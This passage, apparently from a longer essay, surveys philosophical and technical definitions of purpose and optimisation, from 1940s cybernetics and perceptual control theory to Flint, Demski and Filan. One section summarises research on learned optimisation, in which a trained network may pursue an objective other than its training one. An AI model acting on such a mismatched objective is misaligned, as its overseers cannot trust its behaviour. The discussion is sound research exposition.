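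Neither has any feedback, so both would count, like the snake, as purposeful but not teleological. The objection therefore applies only to the looser class of purposeful things, where membership depends entirely on an observer's interpretation. The weaker principle would exclude them, because the clock would have broken down at the same moment even if the new year had begun in March, whereas the snake would have struck somewhere else if the frog had been there.

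The journal printed Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, directly after Taylor's criticism. They complain that Taylor seems to object to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. They insist that observers must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying or guessing at the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, quotes their best example, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a human driver. With either kind of steering, the car turns left if the man dodges left.

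They also criticised their opponent for never explaining what he meant by purpose. In a rejoinder in the same issue, he accepted the criticism and defined behaviour as purposive if it comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly enough to include those the person never thinks about. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

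On this definition, the car's behaviour does not determine its purpose. The driver might want to kill the man, frighten him or return a wallet he has dropped, and each aim could produce the same turns until the last few metres. The driver can tell which aim it is without watching the car. The rejoinder also repeats the first paper's doubt that an observer can identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on the purposes of its makers.

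### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler added two objections at the end of the 1950s, in *Thoughts on Teleology*. The first is that the goal may not exist. A cat can crouch at a mousehole for an hour with no mouse behind it. Most people would say that the cat is after a mouse, but no signal can come from a mouse that is not there. At best, the cat is responding to the hole, or to the smell of a mouse that has gone. It also cannot be approaching a definite correlation with an object that does not exist, so the principle that counts the snake's behaviour as purposeful excludes the cat's.

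Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whose courses Wiener had attended, discussed a similar case in 1918. Someone can hunt for a pin without responding to any particular pin, even when there is none to find. Perry compared the search to a lock, and finding a pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed. By the same reasoning, the cat counts as waiting for a mouse because it would pounce if one came out.

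Scheffler's other objection is that a description in terms of feedback can fit several goals at once. A cat waiting for a mouse at an empty mousehole would also pounce on a vole, a shrew or a toy on a string. The difficulty is just as great when the object exists. A torpedo that steers by sound may be heading for a ship, the ship's propeller or the loudest noise in the area. As long as the three are in the same place, every correction that brings the torpedo closer to one brings it closer to the others, so the feedback is not enough to determine which one is the goal.

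*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by observing behaviour or by looking for goals in a model's internal states. Scheffler's cases support only the claim about behaviour. They show that behaviour on one occasion is not enough to identify the goal, which is a reason to observe more occasions or examine internal states.

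Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that these critics objected to treating the behaving system as a black box and to calling the result "teleological", but mostly did not object to the idea of feedback. One could therefore keep that idea and look for the goal in the system's internal workings.

### A goal as a reference value

Perceptual control theory takes this approach. William T. Powers, a physicist and engineer, began developing it in the 1950s with another physicist and a clinical psychologist at a veterans' hospital in Chicago. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) treats behaviour as the control of what the organism perceives, whereas most psychology treated it as movement set off by a stimulus.

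*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter that explains the theory, starts with the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles per hour, the device stores an electrical signal that represents that speed and compares it with the signal from the speedometer. In this theory, the stored signal, called the reference value, is the system's purpose. Because this signal is already present in the device, a future state does not have to cause present behaviour.

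Like a thermostat, a cruise control regulates only what it senses, which is the car's speed. Its output varies with hills, headwinds and fouled spark plugs, so someone who knows the set speed can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will burn.

This definition helps explain why a cat would wait at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. Suppose the cat has a reference value for something like the feel of a mouse under its paws, but perceives only a quiet hole. Its perception differs from the reference value whether or not there is a mouse in the wall, so the cat has a reason to stay. Similarly, Romeo would keep climbing if Juliet had left Verona that morning and nobody had told him.

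The theory also addresses the problem of several goals. The chapter describes a Mr Smith walking down the street. He may be taking exercise, calming down after an argument with his wife, breaking in a pair of shoes or going out for a newspaper, and he is certainly wearing out his soles. Byte (1979), a computer magazine, makes the same point about a programmer called Chip, whose work at the keyboard has several accurate descriptions. If Chip buys a microphone and dictates the letters instead, he is still writing the same program, but with different muscles.

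In perceptual control theory, a result is a purpose only if the system has a reference value for it, and every other result is a side effect. An observer can often find out which is which by disturbing one result at a time and seeing which disturbances the system resists. If Mr Smith is out for exercise, for instance, he will probably turn down a lift.

A person can have many purposes at once, but they are arranged in levels. Powers proposed that a control system in the nervous system can send its output to a lower-level system as a reference value, instead of to a muscle. Mr Smith, for example, might want to retire at sixty, and therefore to check his shares, and therefore to buy a newspaper, and therefore to reach the corner shop.

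This answer works better for machines than for cats. An engineer can point to the stored signal in a cruise control, whereas the cat's reference value is a hypothesis based on its behaviour. It is still unclear whether that value specifies a mouse or any small moving animal. The torpedo's purpose is definite under this theory, but its makers may not like the definition, because the purpose is to keep the loudest sound straight ahead rather than to hit the ship.

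Looking for purpose in an internal signal also means giving up part of the 1943 programme, which deliberately excluded the structure of whatever was behaving. A cat sitting still in front of a hole makes no visible corrections, so saying that it has a goal at that moment is a claim about what is inside the cat or what it would do if something changed.

### Whether a thermostat has a purpose

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes both engineered and living control systems as behaving purposefully, but distinguishes them by the source of the reference value. A cruise control has buttons that raise or lower its set speed, while a human driver does not. If a passenger asks the driver to slow down, the driver may speed up out of annoyance.

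According to the theory, a living system's reference values come from within the system. During a fever, the body's reference value for temperature rises above its usual level of about 98.6°F, so the patient feels cold and shivers while already warmer than normal. When the fever breaks, the reference value falls and the patient sweats until the body has cooled.

For other writers, whether something has a purpose depends on where its goal comes from. The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one, and on his view a thermostat only serves the purposes of the people in the house. The psychologist Howard Warren had held in 1916 that self-regulating devices are purposive only in so far as somebody gives them a purpose. Perry required more, namely a system that tries different actions, judges them by a standard and keeps the ones that work. He accepted that a thermostat's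 response offsets the cold, but thought nothing justifies saying that it happens *in order to* offset the cold.

It is hard to separate goals that come from inside a system from goals that come from outside it. A thermostat that learns its schedule from the movements of the people in the house sets its own reference value, but by a rule that its makers chose. People don't choose their normal body temperature either, since evolution set it. A person's highest goals can't have been set by a still higher system in that person. If a system has a purpose only when it set every goal behind that purpose itself, people may not have purposes either.

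Perry's requirement does not have this problem, because it concerns what a system can do, not where its goals came from. A thermostat fails the requirement because it has only one way to respond to the cold. An amoeba that follows whatever it reacts to also fails, so the requirement excludes some living things as well.

### Acts that nobody can correct

Defining purpose as the correction of errors also raises doubt again about whether the snake's behaviour is purposeful. On a strict reading, it is purposeful while the snake lines up the frog, but not once the strike begins.

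Perceptual control theory draws a less sharp line between corrected and uncorrected behaviour. If a snake striking at a frog has a reference value for a frog in its mouth, that value persists during the strike. A miss leaves an error, and the snake may strike again. Each strike is then one correction in a slower loop, like a thermostat that checks the temperature only once an hour. Whether a single strike has a purpose would then depend on what the snake would do after a miss.

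A strict definition of purpose by feedback implies that a thermostat has a purpose and that making a will does not. A definition by desire and belief reverses both conclusions. A woman who leaves her house to her daughter in a will can never see the will carried out or correct the result, but few people would say that making it has no purpose. She wants her daughter to have the house and believes that the will can bring this about. A thermostat has no desires or beliefs, at least on any ordinary understanding of them, so by this definition it has no purpose. Perceptual control theory can reply that the woman is controlling something she does perceive, such as the wording of the document. But she wants her daughter to live in the house once the will is carried out, and she will never perceive that.

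## Optimisation defined as convergence despite perturbation

The accounts of purpose discussed so far start with a particular thing, such as a torpedo, a cat or a woman making her will, and look for what it is trying to do. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint starts with the whole physical system and sets aside intentions, stored goals and the line between an agent and its surroundings. He considers where the system ends up, and whether it still ends up there after somebody interferes.

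Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system, including the contents of any computer memory.

### Overwriting the square root of two

One of Flint's main examples is a program that computes the square root of two. Newton's method does this by repeatedly replacing the current estimate x with the average of x and 2/x. If x is too large, then 2/x is too small, so the average is usually a better estimate. Starting from 1, the method gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142.

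If somebody overwrites the estimate with 10 while the program is running, the next values are 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.4145, and the step after that returns to 1.4142. A second program stores 1.41421356 as a constant and prints it at the end. If somebody overwrites the constant with 10, the program prints 10.

Without interference, the two programs print the same digits. An earlier definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how unlikely it is that an outcome an agent ranks so highly would arise spontaneously. The digits are equally unlikely whichever program printed them. Flint's definition separates the programs because it depends on what happens after a perturbation.

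Flint's own program uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimate a little way down the slope of a function. The function is (x² − 2)², and each step is a thousandth of the slope:

x → x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

If somebody overwrites the estimate with 10, the next values are 6.08 and 5.23, and the program converges to the square root of two. Flint's basin, which includes every number the computer can store, is too large. From 20, the program jumps to −11.84 and settles on *minus* the square root of two, which minimises the function equally well. From 25, it goes to −37.3 and then 170, and the values grow without limit. From 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero.

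None of this counts against the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge, but it does mean that someone has to work out where the edge is.

### Builders, satellites, balls and trees

Flint imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, beds, power, materials, a blueprint and good reasons to follow it. The chamber tends towards a configuration that contains the house in the blueprint. The builders would replace a wall the next day if somebody took it down at night. But if somebody scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no builders are left, the chamber has left its basin, the set of configurations from which it tends towards the finished house.

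A satellite has no such tendency. If one in a circular orbit 400 kilometres up speeds up by ten metres per second, the far side of its orbit rises by about 35 kilometres and, apart from the slow effect of air resistance, stays there. Flint therefore excludes satellites, although later in the essay he mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. A limit cycle is a loop that nearby paths approach, whereas a satellite pushed off its orbit follows a different orbit.

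Whether the satellite counts as an optimising system also depends on the choice of target. A commenter on the essay pointed out that air resistance gradually brings a low satellite down from almost any orbit, so it is an optimising system if the target is burnt wreckage on the ground. If it has thrusters that correct its course, it is also an optimising system for the original orbit, at least until the fuel runs out.

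A ball in a valley counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the valley, even if somebody pushes it on the way. A wall across the slope would stop it. Flint then adds a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom and can lift it over the wall. The target is the same, but the system can now recover from more kinds of perturbation. Flint calls this robustness, and optimisation is a matter of degree because systems differ in how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb and how large those perturbations can be.

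The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing a single bit in its memory could disable it, and reversing one sign in its program could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill. The system would then still converge, but on a different target. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can redirect it in this way. The ball and valley alone are not retargetable, since changing where the lowest point is would require moving a lot of earth.

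Flint's other measure, duality, is how far an observer can divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The robot and the ball are easy to divide this way, but a tree is not. Flint imagines a tree in a sealed block of soil and air, a hundred metres on each side. It grows from a seed to full size and can sprout a new trunk if cut off at the base. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it is not a part of the block that makes this one grow. The tree's DNA is in the block, but it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to a few copies hardly matters. Retargeting a tree is difficult for the same reason, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

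Flint concludes that it is often a mistake to ask which part of an optimising system is "the optimiser". He applies this to a person who is trying to make money. The person needs a liver to do so, but that doesn't make the liver the part that pursues the money.

### Convergence without a sensor

Flint's definition does not require the system to observe anything. Suppose it is 0°C outside the heated room from the earlier sections, and somebody has fixed the furnace valve at 40 percent. The room drifts towards 20°C whether it starts at 5°C or 30°C. If somebody opens a window for ten minutes, the room cools and then drifts back. The room and furnace together are therefore an optimising system by this definition, even though the heater is open-loop.

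A thermostat would make the system more robust. If the weather gets five degrees colder and stays that way, the room with the fixed valve settles at 15°C, while one with a thermostat stays close to 20°C. The room has a basin even without feedback control, which extends it to include more kinds of weather and weaker furnaces. A fixed sequence of actions fails to produce convergence only where the surroundings preserve errors, as with the position of a car following hardcoded turns, or enlarge them, as with a broom balanced on a hand.

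Observing the motion alone may not even reveal whether there is a sensor. Consider a ball in a bowl whose curve near the bottom has a radius of one metre. For small displacements, and ignoring the ball's spin, gravity and friction give

acceleration = −9.8x − cv,

where x is the distance from the lowest point in metres, v is the velocity and c depends on the friction. Now put a trolley on a level track with a sensor that measures its distance x from a mark. Program the motor to produce an acceleration of −9.8x, and suppose that the friction is the same. The trolley obeys the same equation. Ten centimetres from its target, either object accelerates back towards it at 0.98 metres per second squared, and from then on their movements match exactly.

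The trolley's position affects the force on it through a measurement, while the ball's position affects the force on it because the bowl is steeper further out. A target set that draws in nearby states is called an attractor, and many attractors correct deviations without a sensor, as the bowl does. In the terms of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, leaving the ball alone is a blind policy that already removes most of the uncertainty about where it will be.

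The computer scientist Marvin Minsky writes in *Intentions* that a ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get around obstacles, an impression he attributes to the observer. He compares the ball with Builder, a program that stacks blocks, takes them back when somebody removes them and rebuilds its tower when somebody knocks it down. Builder overcomes more complicated obstacles, but Minsky thinks the difference seems much smaller once we know how Builder works.

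### Sommerhoff, Nagel and the ball in the bowl

Long before Flint counted the ball as an optimising system, philosophers and biologists had tried to exclude such cases from definitions of goal-directed behaviour. In 1950, the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed that goal-directed behaviour consists in what he called directive correlation. A circumstance affects both the surroundings and the system's response, and the two effects combine to produce a particular result. They must also combine this way across a range of circumstances, including ones that did not arise.

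The heater with an outdoor sensor is a simple example. A frost makes the house lose more heat and also makes the furnace supply more, so the room stays at 20°C. It would also have stayed at 20°C in a milder or harder frost. Directive correlation therefore covers both feedback and feedforward control, including the snake's strike that was a problem for the 1943 classification.

Sommerhoff also required the response and the surroundings to be variables that could change separately. The frost would still cool the house if somebody gave the furnace the wrong table of valve positions, so the match between the frost and the valve positions needs explaining. For the ball in the bowl, the displacement and the pull towards the centre cannot change separately.

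This rules out the bowl but still admits other devices that few people would call goal-directed. In a gridiron pendulum, steel rods expand downwards in warm weather while brass rods expand upwards. Steel grows by about 12 millionths of its length per degree and brass by about 19. With 190 centimetres of steel and 120 of brass, a rise of ten degrees makes the steel lower the weight by 0.23 millimetres and the brass raise it by the same amount, so the clock keeps time. The pendulum seems to meet every condition, because the temperature affects both metals, their responses offset each other over a wide range of temperatures, and somebody could warm one metal without the other.

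The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for two signs of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach a goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is continuing to reach it despite disturbances. These are close to Flint's basin and robustness, and the ball has both. To exclude such cases, Nagel also required the variables that control the outcome to be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

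When a room is at 15°C, the furnace may be on or off, because the thermostat takes time to respond and may have a broken wire. The room's temperature and the furnace's output are therefore independent at any one moment, and the thermostat connects them only over time. By contrast, a ball ten centimetres from the centre of the bowl can only have a restoring acceleration of 0.98.

Whether a system passes this test depends on which variables the observer picks. A ball ten centimetres from the centre may be at rest, moving in or moving out, so its position and velocity are independent. If velocity counts as the variable that compensates for displacement, the ball passes. A metal bar also passes, because each end can have any temperature at a given moment, yet if somebody heats one end, the temperature evens out along the bar. The bar would then be goal-directed, with a uniform temperature as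 its goal.

The test can also exclude systems that have sensors. The faster the trolley's controller, the more exactly the force follows the position, until the position determines the force, as it does in the bowl. A defender of Nagel could answer that cutting the sensor's wire would separate the two again, but changing the bowl's shape would also separate the ball's position from the force on it. Independence at a moment therefore seems to be a rough sign that a control mechanism is slow or has separate parts, rather than what distinguishes pursuing a goal from settling into an equilibrium.

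Nagel did not think that talk of goals set biology apart from physics. As Patrick Suppes explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, one can formulate classical mechanics in teleological language by using extremal principles, which describe motion as minimising or maximising some quantity. Suppes also compares the search for stability in mechanics with biological arguments about the goal of persistence. Tugby (2024) suggests that thermostats and snake plants are arguably goal-directed systems, and mentions the water and rock cycles as much larger candidates.

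### Devices that create a feedback loop

Flint agrees that the ball has nothing resembling agency. In *Feedback is central to agency*, he suggests that agency requires a device that creates a feedback loop with the world.

The essay describes an adaptive car that falls between the car with the hardcoded route and the car that replans. The adaptive car could follow rules as simple as moving a little to the left whenever another vehicle is too close on the right. Like a thermostat, it calculates an action directly from its sensor readings, without predicting anything.

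Unlike the simpler cars, the replanning car has to predict traffic that its own predictions will change. It simulates each candidate plan and acts on the results, and other drivers react to what it does. If it predicts that a gap will stay open and moves towards it, the driver behind may close the gap. Replanning every few seconds corrects many such errors, but only after the car has begun to act on them.

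Planning cars also usually work in two steps, first working out what is around them and then choosing what to do about it. Flint points out that a car could search for both at once, judging combinations such as "there are two lorries ahead, so brake" by how well the explanation fits the sensor data and how well the plan serves the journey. With a hundred possible explanations and a hundred possible plans, the joint search has 10,000 combinations, while finding the best explanation and then the best plan takes only 200 evaluations. A joint search would also require the car to keep all its past sensor data and repeat much of the work of perception. Flint regards beliefs as a by-product of the division, since they are what perception passes on to planning.

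A tree makes no such division, as far as anyone knows. It still grows less on a shaded side, so Flint counts it as strongly adaptive without search and, in his sense, without beliefs. He adds that nobody has yet built a machine as robust as a tree.

In the first essay, the tree is part of what the system optimises, so there is no separate optimiser. The second essay instead describes a loop between the tree and the light, soil and water around it, so an observer can treat the tree as a device in an environment even if no part of the tree controls the rest.

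### Optimisation and learning

In a review of *The ground of optimization* that won a prize in the *2020 Review* of posts on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy identifies Flint's optimising system with the attractor of dynamical systems theory, a connection that Flint also makes. She argues that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition, because a perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction just gives it a new starting point from which it converges.

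She is right as long as the basin includes everything that somebody might perturb. If it includes only the ball's position, adding a wall changes the rules rather than the starting point. Flint's basin consists of configurations of the whole system, including walls, so for him robustness is the extent of the basin in every direction. Even then, the argument covers only occasional perturbations, because a ball that somebody kicks every second may stay in the valley without ever coming to rest.

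Kosoy's main objection is that the definition omits learning, which she thinks distinguishes agents from other optimising systems. In her account, an agent can steer any universe in a class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that condition, she argues, a theory of the risks from optimisation would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although they call for very different solutions.

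A heating thermostat connected to an air conditioner makes a cold room colder. A controller that learns could correct this by switching the machine on for a few minutes, detecting that the temperature fell, and from then on running it only when the room is too warm. It would work with either a heater or an air conditioner without anybody telling it which one it controlled.

But feedback without learning also copes with some uncertainty about the environment. The integral controller from the section on models brings the room to exactly 20°C whether the furnace has half or three times its expected strength, without determining which. Steering many possible worlds is therefore not enough to separate agents from simple controllers. Kosoy's formula has to rely on the word "learning", meaning that the system uses its observations to determine how its actions work and changes its behaviour accordingly.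 Even that boundary is not sharp, because the integral controller's running total is a kind of memory of how much heat the house needs.

Flint's definition can describe the learning controller as a system with a basin that includes both kinds of house, but it cannot distinguish a basin that is wide because of learning from one that is wide for some other reason. A commenter on the essay came closer by suggesting that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimising system for the task's target, and that its intelligence is more general the more varied the tasks it can solve. Flint liked this and added that the object should succeed in a reasonably broad range of environments. This covers Kosoy's range of possible worlds, but it still measures only whether the object succeeds, not how.

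Kosoy also prefers to use a utility function, which ranks every outcome, rather than a target set, which the system either reaches or does not. A commenter raised the case of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no final configuration to reach. Flint replied that every system maximises some ranking, so a definition based on rankings risks including everything. He accepted that a ranking might work if there were a way to measure how tightly it constrains what the system does. A rock would then score zero, because every configuration is equal in the ranking that fits its behaviour.

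### Death and disorder as targets

The requirement that the target be small is meant to exclude systems that merely decay. In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see, and it tends to increase in a closed system. Flint considers the universe at most an extremely weak optimising system, even though it could be described as converging on a state of maximum entropy, because nearly all possible configurations are already in or near that state. In *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, he excludes a bomb for the same reason. An AI that systematically took things apart would count as an optimising system, if only because it would keep itself intact.

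If 100 gas molecules all start in the left half of a box, they soon spread out, and they spread out again if somebody pushes them back. In about 96 percent of the ways to divide the molecules between the two halves, there are between 40 and 60 on the left. The gas reaches this target reliably, but the target excludes only about 4 percent of the possible arrangements. A target of having all the molecules on the left would exclude all but one of about 10³⁰ arrangements.

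A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that a system which brings nearly every configuration into its target must be a strong optimiser. This treats reliability as the measure of strength, but if the target included every configuration, a system would reach it every time, whatever it did.

A more serious objection is that, under the laws of physics, no closed system seems to meet Flint's definition. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores, it releases heat, and the number of possible microscopic arrangements increases. Even the ball in the valley warms the ground by friction as it comes to rest. If the configurations are arrangements of atoms, as Flint insists, the target is no smaller than the basin. Flint suggests supplying power from outside or setting a time limit, but he offers these to answer a different worry, that every system eventually decays. A time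 limit would not help here, because entropy increases while the mushroom is growing.

The target is small only in a coarser description, such as the position of the ball or the shape of the mushroom, and somebody has to choose that description. The choice can make a system look as powerful as one likes. A program that keeps resetting an 8-bit variable to zero reduces 256 possible values to one. With a 64-bit variable, it reduces about 18 billion billion values to one, and it is no harder to write.

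Measuring size by probability doesn't remove the choice. As *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* points out, a system that is good at reaching its target makes the target likely, and therefore large by that measure. The probabilities would have to come from somewhere else, such as from what would happen if the robot were not in the valley.

Death raises the same question, because many configurations count as dead. In Flint's terms, an optimising system dies when it leaves its basin, so death is a failure to converge. But death can be a small target if it is described precisely enough. In Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three. If every live cell is alone or in an isolated pair, and no dead cell touches three or more live ones, the whole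 board is empty one step later. Many different boards therefore lead to a single configuration, the empty board.

Researchers who applied Flint's definition to the game first counted the empty board as an optimising system for this reason. They withdrew the example because the same argument would admit every finite pattern. A few cells added far from any such pattern can die out without affecting it. One reader accepted this result and compared it to two distant planets that will collide whatever people on Earth do.

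## Fixed behaviour produced by earlier search, design or learning

Flint's definition excludes the car with the hardcoded turns because it cannot return to its route after a crosswind pushes it off. Yet somebody may have chosen those turns very well. Suppose a car's computer simulates a million routes across a city, picks the fastest, switches off every sensor and sets off. The turns come from a search, but none of them can change during the drive. If an engineer instead ran the search at the factory and stored only the winning list of turns in an identical car, a bystander could not tell the two cars apart.

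Whether either car optimises depends on whether optimising means searching or correcting, and on whether the search has to happen inside the car.

### Bottle caps and livers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, the car that simulates routes is an optimiser while it plans, but the engineer's car never is, even though it performs equally well.

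"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something that has been optimised but does not itself optimise. The cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by comparing possible tools. The paper describes plants similarly, as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. Human brains also run their own searches, which is how people came to build computers, which had no precedent in human evolution.

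The distinction matters to Hubinger and colleagues because training a neural network is a search, and the network it finds might run another search for something slightly different. Once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the objective used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes was red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may have learned to look for red things, in which case it will ignore a blue door.

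The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where he credits the idea to the AI researcher Abram Demski. Filan was attacking a definition on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap meets this definition. So does Filan's liver, with his bank balance as the quantity, since he could not earn money without a liver. He wanted a definition that somebody could check by reading a program's code, because one reason to define optimisers is to avoid running dangerous ones. In a later review of the post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had found such a definition.

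A commenter suggested calling the cap and the liver "downstream from an optimiser", since design produced the cap and evolution produced the liver. Filan replied that, by that wording, natural selection would also be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter added that the optimiser must come earlier in the causal chain. With that condition, the phrase fits the engineer's car well, but it describes the car's history without specifying what the car itself is doing.

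The definition by results also excludes some systems that it ought to include. Filan makes this point in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, using a type of thought experiment from moral philosophy. In the usual version, someone decides to commit a crime, unaware that a hidden device would have forced them to do it if they had decided against it. They still seem responsible, even though they could not have done otherwise. A heating system can have the same structure. If a spare thermostat takes over whenever the main one fails, removing the main one makes no difference to the room's temperature, even though the main one controls the room all winter.

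A definition that requires internal search avoids these cases, but it excludes every thermostat and nearly every plant. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to their paper, Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process tries many options, evaluates each one, and outputs one of them. Trying an option does not make any other option better or worse, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and gets partial feedback along the way. Every decision changes both the outcome and the choices that remain.

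It is much easier to measure how well a selection process has done than a control process. If a car's computer finds the best of a million routes, a route picked at random would do as well only one time in a million, so the search achieves about 20 bits of optimisation. A control process has no such list of options, so somebody has to decide what to compare its result with. If it is 0°C outside and a thermostat holds a room at 20°C, the room is 20 degrees warmer than it would be without heating, but no warmer than it would be with the heating valve fixed at 40 percent.

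Demski arranges his examples roughly by how much they resemble agents:

- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat has both, and corrects the temperature when it is wrong.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with no target stored in any one place.
- A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but probably steers by formulas. If so, it does not optimise by the internal-search definition, even though it represents an objective.
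- A chess program is a control process, because every move in a game counts, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible ones.

Only the chess program clearly meets the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before that point.

Whether a system searches and whether it corrects errors are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

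| | Corrects errors while acting | Corrects nothing while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Searches before acting | Chess program, replanning car | Car that plans a route and then drives blind |
| Does no search of its own | Thermostat, plant, guided missile | Bottle cap, timer, car with the engineer's route |

The two blind cars are hard to place in Demski's scheme. They are control processes only in the sense that each, like a missile, gets one attempt at the drive. Neither has the sensors that his control processes use.

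The search that produced the route, however, may well have used feedback. The computer might change one turn in a candidate route, simulate the drive, and keep the change if the journey gets shorter, so each result affects what it tries next. If it had instead worked through a list of routes in a fixed order, the results would have affected only which route it chose. Because the feedback comes from a simulation of the city, the drive can fail even if the search was faultless, for example if workmen have closed a bridge that is open in the simulation. Demski compares the difference between selection and control to the difference between a map and the territory, at least for controllers that search inside a model.

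Demski also looks for a more exact test to distinguish selection from control, and finds a counterexample to each one he considers. The first is whether the process gets perfect feedback about each option, as selection would. But training a neural network gives only rough feedback about each set of weights, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The second is whether earlier choices leave later ones unaffected, as they would in selection. This is also true of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, but Demski calls the gambler's problem one of control because every pull costs real money. His best candidate is that a selection process may perform badly until the end, while a control process has to perform well throughout. His counterexample is evolution, a selection process in which every trial is a real life. He suspects that selection and control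 are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

Selection and control can contain each other. A chess program has selection inside control. Many controllers, including robots trained in simulation and evolved animals, come from an earlier search. A good search also contains something like a controller, which decides what to try next when each trial takes computing time.

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) applies the distinction between selection and control to human lives. The head of a company steers it by making continual adjustments, which is control. A school pupil who wants to run a company one day is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and has to select a plan first. This makes selection look like the outer loop and control the inner one. Ngo then suggests that the standards people use to select plans come from another control process, in which they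 try to maintain an identity such as "I'm successful", which would make control the outermost loop.

This adds a hypothesis about human motives, supported by examples rather than evidence, but does not revise Demski's distinction, which already allowed either process to contain the other. A commenter also objected that choosing a career is control in Demski's sense, because the pupil will have only one of the careers. For the commenter, selection would be more like learning half a dozen dances, performing them all for a coach, and asking which is best. Like the car with a planner, the pupil does both, using selection to compare imagined careers and control while living one of them.

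### Solving in one step

Some programs find the best answer without converging on it or comparing options. A commenter on Flint's essay gave the example of a program that minimises a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero. For the function x³ − 6x, with x positive, the slope is 3x² − 6, which is zero at the minimum, x = √2. The program does not start with a poor estimate and improve it. If somebody changes the 6 to a 9 before the program finds the slope, it returns √3 and does not correct the error.

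The program therefore fails Flint's definition. It also fails the internal-search definition if searching means comparing candidates, because it represents the objective but never evaluates it at any x. Most people would still say it optimises. The commenter pointed out that "find the x that minimises this function" contains no reference to time, so it would be surprising if optimisation had to be gradual.

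David Manheim, who has developed Demski's distinction further, puts such cases in a separate category, direct solution. In his view, a one-step optimiser relies completely on its internal model, here the formula, instead of iterating. If the formula is correct, so is the answer, but the procedure would not reveal a mistake in the formula. The method also needs a formula. An engineer who can find out how much fuel a furnace burns at each setting only by running it has no formula to differentiate and must try different settings.

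A direct solution often contains an iterative step. To print the digits of the square root of two, the program might use Newton's method, which recovers if somebody overwrites the estimate. But this loop computes the square root of whatever number the earlier steps supply. After the change from 6 to 9, it would converge just as reliably on the square root of three. The loop therefore corrects errors only within a smaller problem than the one the user cares about.

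The method used to find a plan doesn't affect how well the plan works when something unexpected happens. In the two-oven example, someone could calculate the best settings directly from the cost formula, or a computer could find them by testing thousands of pairs. Either way, the settings are fixed, so they don't compensate if the first oven runs cool.

### Can an open-loop system optimise?

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, argues that an open-loop system can be good at achieving a goal but cannot itself optimise. In his example of a machine that makes paperclips, an open-loop version carries on as before if its output falls, and something else has to improve it. A closed-loop version could change how it works in response, if its makers had given it the means. Worley proposes restricting AI systems that can modify their own behaviour without a training process that involves a person.

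His claim is true if optimising means learning from the results of one's own actions, since an open-loop system receives no information about those results, but false if optimising includes finding a good plan. The car that simulates a million routes has optimised its journey before it sets off, even though it can't improve the journey afterwards.

Feedback does not guarantee improvement. A thermostat responds to the results of its actions all winter, but it works no better in March than in November because its policy for correcting the temperature never changes. Worley's self-improving paperclip machine also needs a way to use its results to change its policy.

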